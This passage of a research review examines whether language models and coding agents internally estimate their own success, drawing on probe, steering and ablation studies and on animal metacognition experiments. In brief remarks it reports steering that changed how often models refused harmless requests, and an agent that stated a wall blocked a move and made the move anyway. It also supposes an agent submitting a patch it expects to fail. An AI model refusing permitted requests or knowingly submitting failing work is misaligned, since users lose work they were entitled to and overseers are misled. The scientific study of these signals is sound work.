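Text-only predictors sometimes came close to the probes in coding as well. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, linear probes scored 0.91 and 0.90 for two small Qwen coding models, while predictors based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and 0.84. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the word-frequency predictor scored 0.83, slightly higher than the probe's 0.81.

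The probes can be useful even if they mostly measure difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose among several models or reasoning settings for each problem, picking the one with the highest predicted success after a deduction for cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting and cost about 70% less.

### Signs in the first steps of reasoning

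Researchers can also apply a probe after the model has started to reason. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activity at the first step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of what a probe achieved with the full reasoning. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model "knows" from the start whether it will succeed. However, if the later steps add so little, the probe may be learning mostly from the question. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong reasoning grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the steps, which looks more like a response to the attempt itself.

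Bulut recreated a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. It had an AUROC of 0.849 across all problems but only 0.496, no better than guessing, when comparing attempts at the same problem. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test on new problems, simple facts about the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.85. That test was small, and the margin of error for the improvement ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 0.167.

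Kirin found a sign of how an attempt was going in the internal activity of Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin had the model solve logic puzzles and probed its activity over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. On a further 1,164 puzzles, the model's confidence in its words, combined with simple facts about the puzzle, predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the correct one had the higher probe score 74% of the time.

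The first of these comparisons used only 73 pairs, though a second set of puzzles gave the same figure. On GSM8K, the results were too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. A separate language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so a careful reader could have got much of the information from the text alone.

### Agents partway through a task

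Agents get feedback as they work, so their internal activity could carry more information about success than that of a model that has only read a question. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had up to ten turns per attempt in one of three environments, where they ran commands in a Linux shell, queried a database, or wrote and tested Python functions.

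The main probe predicted success from the model's internal activity at the end of each action, averaged over all actions except the final command to submit. A second method used 28 measurements of how the activity changed during the attempt. In each of the nine combinations of model and environment, the better of the two had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84. The strongest comparison method, which used the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, scored between 0.58 and 0.80. The better internal method beat it in all nine combinations, by 0.03 to 0.14.

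These results don't show that the agents' activity predicted success in advance. The average covers the whole attempt, including actions the agent took after seeing error messages or query results. By the last few turns, an agent's program may already have run correctly, and the probe may be detecting that rather than predicting success.

Kirin found this problem in an earlier version of the logic experiment, which probed everything before the line giving the final answer. In 56% of the answers, the correct conclusion already appeared in the reasoning before that line. Mammen and colleagues propose using their probe to catch failures before an action takes effect, but they tested it only on averages over complete attempts.

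The models also attempted each task only once, always choosing the most probable next word, and none of the comparison methods used the text of the task. A probe that had learned only which tasks are hard could therefore have produced similar scores.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the timing problem by training a separate probe for each round. They ran three small models in a crafting game and a simulated online shop, and stopped an attempt when its predicted chance of failure was too high. In the best case, this cut token use by 60.2% while aiming to let 90% of successful attempts finish. The probes were usually informative after the first round, when predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance. In the shop, though, the probe for Llama-3.2-3B became useful only after two rounds.

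Over a third of the attempts ended within two rounds, so one round can be a large part of an attempt. Ruan and colleagues tested the probes on tasks they hadn't been trained on, so the probes couldn't simply have memorised which tasks the agents failed, but they could still have detected features that make a new task hard. Each task had four or eight attempts, so Ruan and colleagues could have held difficulty constant by comparing attempts at the same task, but the reported scores combine attempts at different tasks.

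Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 with newer and larger agents. They probed Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the two models whose success rates had correlated closely across 500 tasks, using attempts that Silva and colleagues had recorded. The probes read the models' internal activity after one, three, five and ten turns. Their average AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen.

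The method could detect a signal when there was one. When the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome, the probe's AUROC was 1.000. The activity also contained much other information, including which code repository the agent was working on. For Laguna, the data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53. So if the agent in the login repair were like these, we could learn almost nothing from a probe of its early turns about whether this attempt would go better than another.

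### Larger models

Several of these studies found that probes work better on larger models. P(IK) transferred better to new tasks as model size increased, and the trivia direction was most consistent in the 70-billion-parameter model. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that the Brier score of a correctness probe improved from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. That improvement could be due to the larger model succeeding more often. If the success rate rose from 80% to 86%, the Brier score from always predicting the average success rate would improve from 0.160 to 0.120.

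The trend may reverse for attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the visible behaviour of 17 models. The AUROC for distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A strong agent's activity might therefore contain a good estimate of which tasks it can do, but little information about which attempt will fail. However, these figures come from behaviour, and the probes on internal activity covered only two models.

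### What the probe itself contributes

A probe learns from labels that researchers supply, so it can compute an estimate of success that the model itself never computes. Suppose a model's activity records that a question is about an obscure person and, separately, that it asks for an exact date. The model might use the first to look for related facts and the second to format its answer. A probe trained on right and wrong answers would learn to lower its score for each, because both make success less likely. That score would predict success even if the model never combined the two.

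Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some evidence that probes rely on cues specific to one kind of question. When they trained probes separately on their smaller datasets, most of the resulting directions had almost nothing in common. The direction trained on trivia is better evidence of a general estimate, since it also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and sums.

An engineer can use the probe's score to decide which model should handle a question, whether or not the probed model uses such an estimate itself. Finding out whether it does requires an intervention such as steering.

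## Does the internal estimate affect what the model does?

Researchers test whether a model uses a success estimate by changing its internal activity and watching how it behaves. Besides steering, the main method is ablation, which switches chosen units off.

### What steering and ablation can establish

Steering adds the same list of numbers to a layer's activity at every word:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's normal activity, v is a direction of length 1, and α sets how far and which way to push h along v. If v carries a success estimate that the model uses, a positive α should make the model keep going and check its work less, and a negative α should make it treat its work as more likely to be wrong. In the login repair, a negative α might lead the agent to run another test or drop its diagnosis.

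If the behaviour changes, activity along that direction can affect it. It may not do so in normal use, because α can push the activity beyond its usual range. Almost any large push also disrupts a network, so researchers compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. They can also reverse the push and check whether the behaviour changes in the opposite way, which disruption alone is unlikely to cause.

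Ablation sets chosen units to zero, or to their average value, and tests what the model can no longer do. If the behaviour changes, it depended on something in those units, though not necessarily the information the researchers were looking for. If nothing changes, the model may store the same information elsewhere.

The pattern of effects can help show what the altered activity represents, which neither method reveals on its own. If it represents an estimate of success, altering it should mainly affect choices that depend on that estimate, such as whether to stop, start again or ask for help, and should have much less effect on the model's ability to carry out each step.

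### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction like this in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They started with a game in which a player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 for success or −1 for failure. The player gets up to five attempts at each paragraph. The criterion never changes, so once a player works it out, they can satisfy it on the first attempt at each new paragraph.

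The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 of these games using 50 criteria, with the player discovering the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph. They then recorded Qwen3-8B's activity on the first paragraph after the discovery, and split it at the point where the text met the criterion. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split comes at the dash. The value axis is the average over all games of

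v = (mean activity after the split) − (mean activity before the split)

On 25 new criteria, activity along this axis distinguished text after the split from text before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

However, value in the strict sense should hardly change at the split, because success is already likely before the dash, when the player has stated the right criterion and is about to satisfy it. The text before and after the split differs more clearly in whether the requirement has been met. The axis could also partly record position, since the text after the split always comes later in the paragraph, including in the test games. Other tasks provide better evidence that the axis concerns the model's prospects.

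Qwen3-8B attempted 455 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the researchers asked it whether each answer was correct. Activity along the axis was higher when the model answered "yes" than when it answered "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply mark agreement. Before the model replied, this activity already separated the answers it usually judged correct from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. These results link the axis to the model's stated confidence, which may differ from whether its answers are correct.

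Activity along the axis also correlated with backtracking. Of 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Activity was lower on average in those attempts, and it fell sharply just before the phrase.

Jiang and colleagues then steered the model. They gave it 400 unfinished attempts and asked whether each would reach the right answer. The model said "yes" more often when steered up and less often when steered down, and the effect again reversed when they asked the opposite question. While the model was solving problems, steering up suppressed backtracking and steering down caused it. On 225 programming problems, steering up produced shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds). Steering down produced longer programs with rambling comments.

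Damage to the network would not easily explain these opposite effects. The backtracking result is the most relevant to a success estimate, because backtracking is a kind of restart. But the researchers detected backtracking from a list of phrases, so steering that only made the model's writing more assertive would also have lowered the count. A stronger test would let the model give up for a fixed reward.

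### How preference training moves the axis

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable and the other less so. Jiang and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from short lists. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

Nothing in this training referred to the value axis. Yet when the researchers put each word from a list into the model's reply, the preferred word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. The figure rose in 44 of the 50 copies. This change was much smaller than the one in choices, and on most lists the preferred word still didn't have the highest value.

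The training also affected unrelated programming work. The researchers asked 20 of the copies to solve programming problems, each using its preferred word when naming functions and variables. The programs became terser, with fewer comments and type hints, as they had under upward steering. Using other words did not have this effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

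If the axis does carry a success estimate, training on something irrelevant to success, such as calling a variable "keyboard", can distort it. The model then explains its work less, even though the program is no more likely to work.

### What else the axis might track

The preferred word might have a higher value because the model in some sense likes it. If the axis recorded liking, training should have raised the word's value in the user's prompt as well as in the model's own reply. To test this, Jiang and colleagues also measured its value in the prompt. In ten of the trained copies, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest rose from 24.1% before training to 35.9% after it in the reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the prompt.

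Jiang and colleagues also built a second direction from the same games by comparing the whole paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. The preferred word rose along this "boundary axis" in both places. Steering a word in the user's prompt along the boundary axis raised the rate at which the original model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%, while steering along the value axis did not raise it. They conclude that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, while the value axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing.

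Work on another model supports this distinction. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe whose predictions of Gemma 3 27B's task preferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured preferences. Steering along the probe's direction, up on one task's description and down on the other's, shifted choices by about 17% on pairs where the model had no firm preference. Random directions had almost no average effect. A direction found from preferences can therefore change choices when researchers apply it to the options, whereas applying the value axis this way in Qwen3-8B did not.

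The evidence that the direction doesn't track liking doesn't rule out that it tracks fluency, meaning how closely a text matches what the model would have written. DPO makes the preferred word more probable in the model's reply but doesn't train the model to predict it in the user's prompt. Activation along a direction that tracked fluency would therefore also rise only in the reply.

Results on code also fit this reading. Jiang and colleagues corrupted correct programs in several ways, all of which tended to lower the value. Replacing variable names with single letters had a clearer effect than inserting bugs, even though only the bugs could stop a program from working. A good estimate of the program's success should respond more to the bugs. But renaming variables makes code harder to follow, so it could also make the model less confident that it understands the program.

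A third possibility is that the axis tracks expected approval, since the +1 in the games came from the user. The researchers measured the axis on 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. Some of the lowest values were for politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?", and some of the highest were for requests to extract a figure from a text in a fixed format. The model did not show this pattern before it was trained to be an assistant.

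A political question may be easy to answer but hard to answer without displeasing someone. If a model's rewards come from human ratings, though, expected approval is its value, so both readings can be right. They would make different predictions on tasks where a wrong answer pleases the user.

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) interpret a related direction more broadly. They trained models in a maze of emoji, rewarding them for reaching one symbol and punishing them for reaching another. They chose symbols without emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index. The directions for rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite. Steering along them changed the model's confidence and backtracking, but also how positive its writing was and how often it refused harmless requests.

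The same steering worked in models that had never trained in the maze, so the direction must have existed before the maze training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version of the work, adds that the effects largely remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues call the direction a "functional welfare axis", meaning that it tracks how well things are going for the model's goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

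Values on this axis were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. But the axis seems to represent more than a success estimate, because a low chance of success doesn't explain why a model would refuse a harmless request. The axis may not appear in every model. *functional wellbeing*, an informal replication still in progress, reports nearly opposite directions in Qwen3-14B but not in Llama-3.1-8B, which had not mastered the maze.

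*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the value axis combines registering failure with reacting to it. Steering a failing model up this axis might make it falsely estimate that it is succeeding, or it might weaken the reaction while the estimate stays low. Either would reduce backtracking. In Qwen3-8B, steering along the axis also changed the model's predictions about its unfinished attempts. This fits a change in the estimate, but a model could also answer more confidently while its estimate stayed the same.

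Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that features of their artificial games may have shaped the axis, and that they don't know which stage of training produced it. They built a similar axis in a 49-billion-parameter model for a separate study of how that model responds to tests, but they ran the steering experiments only on Qwen3-8B. Larger models may not use such an axis in the same way.

### Switching off "value neurons"

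Xu and colleagues looked for individual units, each one entry in a layer's activation vector, instead of a direction. They used the temporal-difference error to train a small nonlinear probe to predict success throughout an attempt, and ranked units by how much weight the probe gave them. The probe predicted success about as well from the top 1% of units as from all of them. They named these top units "value neurons". In the model they used for ablation, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, 1% is about 36 of a layer's 3,584 units.

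This model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, after the researchers set 1% of the units in a single layer to zero.

| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random units | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Units most useful for predicting the next word | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
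| Units chosen by a standard pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The model needs these units to solve problems, but they may not estimate its chance of success. Some might instead encode how many steps a problem requires. If so, a probe would give them large weights because the model fails more often on long problems, and the model might also use them to plan its solution. Setting them to zero would then ruin its performance on mathematics problems even if no unit estimated its chance of success.

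With the value neurons in layer 5 turned off, the model solved almost no problems. Losing a success estimate would not by itself explain that much damage. A model that couldn't judge its prospects might check its work or give up at the wrong times, but it should still solve easy problems.

Xu and colleagues also found that setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero cut accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy little on two tests of factual recall (from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%). They suggest this difference may mean the neurons are specifically related to reward. But a model can also succeed or fail at recalling a fact, so a general estimate of success should be relevant to both kinds of task.

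The length of the answers could explain the difference. Suppose the damage gives each word a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer. A one-word answer would avoid such an error 99.5% of the time, but a 200-word solution would do so only 37% of the time.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. They note that a probe trained on different attempts might select different units. The selected units might also overlap with those that have unusually large activity, which could make them important for other reasons. In further tests on layer 2, switching off units chosen for large activity did much less damage than switching off the selected units, but they still list the overlap as unresolved.

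They also looked for units that track changes in the model's chances of success, and called them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. To measure these changes, they had the model finish its solution several times from the end of each paragraph, then compared the success rates after consecutive paragraphs. In the examples they show, one unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error.

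Across all layers, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes was only 0.281, even though the test left out changes of 0.3 or less. Still, when a search program used the predictions to choose among four possible next steps, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. This doesn't show that the model itself acts on the signal, because the search program made the choices.

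To connect the value neurons to the dopamine neuron, Xu and colleagues set 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model to zero. This shifted the dopamine neuron's peaks and dips, while zeroing random units had little effect. But zeroing just 1% of one layer had nearly destroyed the smaller model's mathematical ability, so this much larger ablation could have disrupted the pattern regardless of what the value neurons represent.

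### A signal that follows the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a model would reject its own wrong answer. If the probabilities that select an answer were also the model's only source of confidence, the chosen answer would always get the highest confidence. To reject it, the model needs a partly separate evaluation, which decision researchers call a second-order model of confidence. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can still recognise that their guess is wrong.

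Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next word. It was then shown each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

The researchers probed the model's activity at the line break right after the first answer. Language models process text from left to right, so this activity couldn't depend on the later request to check the answer. Among wrong answers, it still predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of visible signals, such as stated confidence and word probabilities, reached 0.715.

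The line break also held some information about which errors the model could fix. In the 856 cases where the model changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The visible signals scored 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. On a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.774 and the visible signals 0.568.

This is a weak estimate of whether the next attempt will succeed. Some errors may be fixable just because the question is easy, but the probe still improved predictions after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

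They then tested whether the line break affects the model's verdict. They measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When they replaced the numbers that encode the answer's words with averages, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at only the line break, in layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89. Restoring it at two later positions had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from those positions too.

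Ablating the line break alone made almost no difference. The last word of the answer carried overlapping information. Replacing only that word's activity in layer 27 with an average gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing the line break's activity as well gave 0.31. From the first ablation alone, one might have wrongly concluded that the line break plays no part.

The line break could contain a copy of the answer as well as an evaluation of it. If so, restoring it might only have let later layers judge the answer afresh. These interventions also concern error detection, while the evidence about which errors the model can fix comes only from probes.

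### When beliefs and actions diverge

An agent can also have relevant information and still act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid, collecting a key to open a door. They examined the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, not its chance of success.

The researchers used probes to estimate these beliefs and inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each situation. They define the belief-action gap as

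gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

with both expectations based on the estimated beliefs. For example, suppose a probe gives a 0.75 chance that the agent is in one cell and a 0.25 chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.5. Moving right is worth 1 from either. If the agent moves right, the gap is 0.5.

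Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probe's accuracy in locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the improvement didn't come with more precise beliefs.

The inferred values were not very reliable, however. They predicted only 29.2% of moves made without reasoning (guessing among the four directions would get 25%) and 45.2% of moves made after reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore be measurement error. Okcu and colleagues also give three simpler examples, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but selected that direction anyway.

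Steering had little effect on these choices. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Adding a sentence to the written reasoning that said the model's second choice was correct had a far greater effect. The model always switched when it had given less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failure of these steering edits doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

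If success estimates work similarly, an agent might register that its login patch will probably fail and submit it anyway. The estimate might influence the agent more once it writes its doubt into its reasoning, for instance with the word "Wait".

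## What does an animal show when it declines a hard test?

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is and check whether the answer is accurate. An animal can't answer, so psychologists study its choices. In an opt-out test, the animal faces a task that varies in difficulty, such as judging whether a sound was long or short. A correct answer earns food, while a wrong one earns nothing and sometimes delays the next trial. As in Watson's simulation, the animal can also decline, often for a smaller but certain reward.

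An animal might decline some trials at random, or because it dislikes gambling. Researchers therefore look for two patterns, which Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe as the usual criteria for metacognition:

- The animal declines more often when the task is harder.
- It is more accurate on tests that it chose to take than on forced tests, where it had no option to decline.

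An animal can meet the second criterion too easily if researchers mix easy and hard trials in the comparison. Suppose a monkey gets 90% of easy trials right and 60% of hard ones, and half of all trials are hard. If it declines every hard trial, its accuracy is 90% on the tests it chooses and 75% on forced ones. An observer who could see which trials were hard could make the same choices. Comparing chosen and forced tests of equal difficulty avoids this, because accuracy is then higher on chosen tests only if the animal can to some extent tell which trials it will get right. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same logic when they compared coding agents' attempts at a single task.

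### The first experiments

The first subject was Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the experiment, which Smith and other colleagues published in 1995. Natua heard a tone and had to give one response if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, so the hardest were almost identical to the 2,100 Hz tone. Natua could also make a third response to skip the trial and get an easy one instead.

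Natua's answers switched from "low" to "high" at about 2,080 Hz, and he skipped trials most often at about 2,085 Hz, where he was likely to make mistakes. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings of hesitation rose and fell with pitch as his skipping did.

It is tempting to conclude that Natua knew he was unsure. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives three other explanations:

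- Natua may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom paid, and avoided those tones. Hampton calls this an environmental cue association.
- He may have learned that his own hesitation tended to come before errors, and used it as a signal to skip. This is a behavioural cue association.
- All three responses were available at once, so the third may have won simply because neither answer attracted him strongly. This is response competition.

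An onlooker could use the first two kinds of cue as well as Natua could. Hampton calls mechanisms that use such cues public and contrasts them with introspection, which relies on information that only the subject has. To tell a colleague whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. But a friend can guess about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. Hampton argues that researchers can probably infer introspection in animals only by ruling out public explanations.

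Early experiments in which rhesus monkeys judged the density of dots on a screen were open to the same three objections. Smith and colleagues dealt with one of them in a memory experiment published in 1998. Monkeys saw four random shapes one after another, then a test shape, and had to report whether it had been in the list. Like people, they remembered the first and last shapes better than the middle ones, and they declined more tests of the middle ones. Each shape's position in the list was random, so nothing about the test shape itself showed whether it would be hard to remember.

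The monkeys could still have relied on their hesitation. One of them, Baker, often declined when the test shape had not been in the list, although he was usually right about such shapes. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was also slow on those trials. If he was, he may have been responding to his slowness rather than to doubt about the answer.

### Deciding before the test appears

In a 2001 experiment, Hampton made monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey studied a picture, waited, and then chose between taking the test, in which it had to pick out the picture from several others, and declining it for a guaranteed but less appealing food. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take.

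Hampton used new pictures every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned to avoid particular ones. They chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had no answers to hesitate over, and no answer could compete with the decision to decline. The monkeys declined more often after long delays than after short ones, and declined most of the tests when he gave them no picture to remember.

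Hampton leaves open one narrow alternative explanation, that a monkey might notice it is inattentive, perhaps from its posture, and learn to decline the test when it is. For this to explain the trials without a picture, however, the appearance of a picture would have to make the monkey attentive.

In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted this design. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to press one lever if it was short (up to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (at least 4.42 seconds). Before the levers appeared, the rat poked its nose into one opening to take the test or another to decline it. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. On forced trials, only the opening that led to the test was available.

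The rats declined more often when the noise's duration was close to the boundary. Their accuracy also fell as the noises became harder to classify, and fell further on forced tests than on chosen ones. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats "know when they do not know the answer". The claim was striking because earlier evidence of metacognition had come mostly from primates. But they didn't test whether the rats would immediately decline hard trials in a new task, so the rats could have learned which durations to avoid.

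### Betting on an answer

In other studies, animals judge an answer after giving it. Kornell, Son and Terrace, in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), worked with rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. In a new memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another. Nine pictures then appeared together, and the monkey had to touch the one it had already seen.

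Before learning whether it was right, the monkey placed a bet. A high bet won three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after a wrong one, and a low bet always won one. The monkey could exchange tokens for food. If p is its chance of being right, the high bet pays more on average when

3p − 3(1 − p) > 1

which means when p is more than two thirds. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors, although they had learned to bet in a different kind of task.

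The monkeys bet after they answered, so the answer and the bet never competed. But by then a monkey had experienced how quickly it answered. Slow answers were more often wrong, and the monkeys tended to bet low after them. A monkey that had learned this habit in the perceptual tasks could have used it in the memory task.

Hampton's assessment of which explanations remain possible is as follows.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
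|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys remembering lists of shapes | No | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys deciding before a memory test | No | Unlikely | No |
| Rats deciding before a duration test | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Monkeys betting after an answer | No | Possible | No |

Introspection could explain all five. Hampton considered it the most likely explanation only for the monkeys that decided before a memory test whether to take it, and he called even that conclusion tentative.

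### How learned payoffs can meet both criteria

Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that an animal could meet both criteria by learning how much reward each option tends to bring when a stimulus seems a certain way to it. This explanation doesn't fit neatly into any of these columns.

Suppose an animal has to judge whether a sound lasts more or less than 4 seconds. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.7 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. Easy sounds are much shorter or longer than 4 seconds, and the animal gets 95% of them right. Hard sounds are close to 4 seconds, and because the animal's sense of time is imprecise, the same sound can seem longer on one trial than on another. On half the hard trials the sound seems clearly short or clearly long, and the animal is right 75% of the time. On the other half it seems to last about 4 seconds, and the animal is right 55% of the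 time.

With enough practice, the animal learns that answering yields an average reward of 0.75 when a hard sound seems clear and 0.55 when it doesn't. If it simply chooses the option with the higher average reward, it will answer on the clear trials and decline on the unclear ones. It will decline half the hard trials and none of the easy ones, which meets the first criterion. Its accuracy will be 0.75 on the hard tests it chooses and (0.75 + 0.55)/2, or 0.65, on forced hard tests, where it must answer the unclear trials too. This meets the second criterion.

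This animal only has to represent how long the sound seemed to last and what rewards have followed similar sounds. It doesn't need any knowledge of its own mind. This is a first-order explanation, because everything it refers to is in the world outside the animal.

Jozefowiez and colleagues call their version the behavioural economic model, and they applied it to Foote and Crystal's rats. If x is how long a noise seemed to last, the three options are worth:

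answer "short": P(short | x) × 6ᶜ

answer "long": P(long | x) × 6ᶜ

decline: 3ᶜ

The simulated rat chooses the option worth most. The number c describes its attitude to risk. If c is 1, the rat has no reason to decline. The likelier of the two answers is right at least half the time, so choosing it earns an average of at least three pellets, while declining earns exactly three.

Many animals, however, prefer a certain reward to a gamble with the same average reward. A value of c below 1 represents this preference by making six pellets worth less than twice as much as three. A value of 0.46 best matched the rats' behaviour. At that value, the simulated rat declines the test when the likelier answer has less than a 73% chance of being right, because 3ᶜ/6ᶜ is about 0.73.

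Jozefowiez and colleagues also estimated how imprecise the rats' sense of time was. If the experiment uses eight equally common noise durations, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, their estimates imply that the simulated rat declines the test when a noise seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. The model then predicts the following behaviour.

| Actual length of noise | Trials declined | Accuracy on chosen tests | Accuracy on forced tests |
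|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (easiest) | 11% | 99% | 97% |
| 3.62 seconds (hardest) | 47% | 66% | 60% |

The model predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests at every duration, but the real rats showed this advantage only at the hardest durations. The simulated rat therefore appeared more metacognitive than the real ones. Jozefowiez and colleagues consider these details unimportant because they wanted to show that a model without metacognition could meet both criteria.

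But the simulated rat does have an estimate of its success. If it answers "short", its probability of being right is P(short | x), and it uses that probability to decide whether to answer. The estimate depends on how long the noise seemed to the rat on that trial, which an onlooker with a stopwatch wouldn't know. The model therefore casts much more doubt on the claim that the rats know about their own minds than on the claim that they estimate their chances. The philosopher Peter Carruthers likewise explains animals' choices in these tests as appraisals of risk.

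### A constant pull towards declining

Smith and other colleagues had proposed an even simpler model in 2008, although Smith has long defended animal metacognition. In their model, the attraction of each answer is strongest for easy stimuli and fades towards the boundary, while declining has the same weak attraction for every stimulus. The animal makes whichever response attracts it most, so it declines when both answers are weaker than declining. Simulations of this model met both criteria.

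This model weakens one defence of the dolphin experiment. Smith, Jackson and Church point out that Natua skipped most often at a pitch only about 15 Hz below the high tone. They think it very unlikely that he could have recognised such tones as a separate category and learned to avoid them. That is a good objection to the idea that he had linked skipping to those particular tones. However, Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, notes that the 2008 model requires no such link, because in that model declining is equally attractive for every stimulus.

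Crystal, who had run the rat experiment with Foote, writes that the 2008 model convinced him the two criteria were not enough. By 2009, in *Metacognition in Animals*, Crystal and Foote had concluded that low-level mechanisms were "sufficient to explain data from existing methods". They had planned to test whether rats would immediately transfer the decline response to a new task, but Crystal now thinks such models undermine the case that had looked promising.

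Later evidence on rats is mixed. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports a pilot study in which four rats failed to seek information they would need later. It also cites positive results from another strain of rats and warns that four animals are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Can learned payoffs explain the memory tests?

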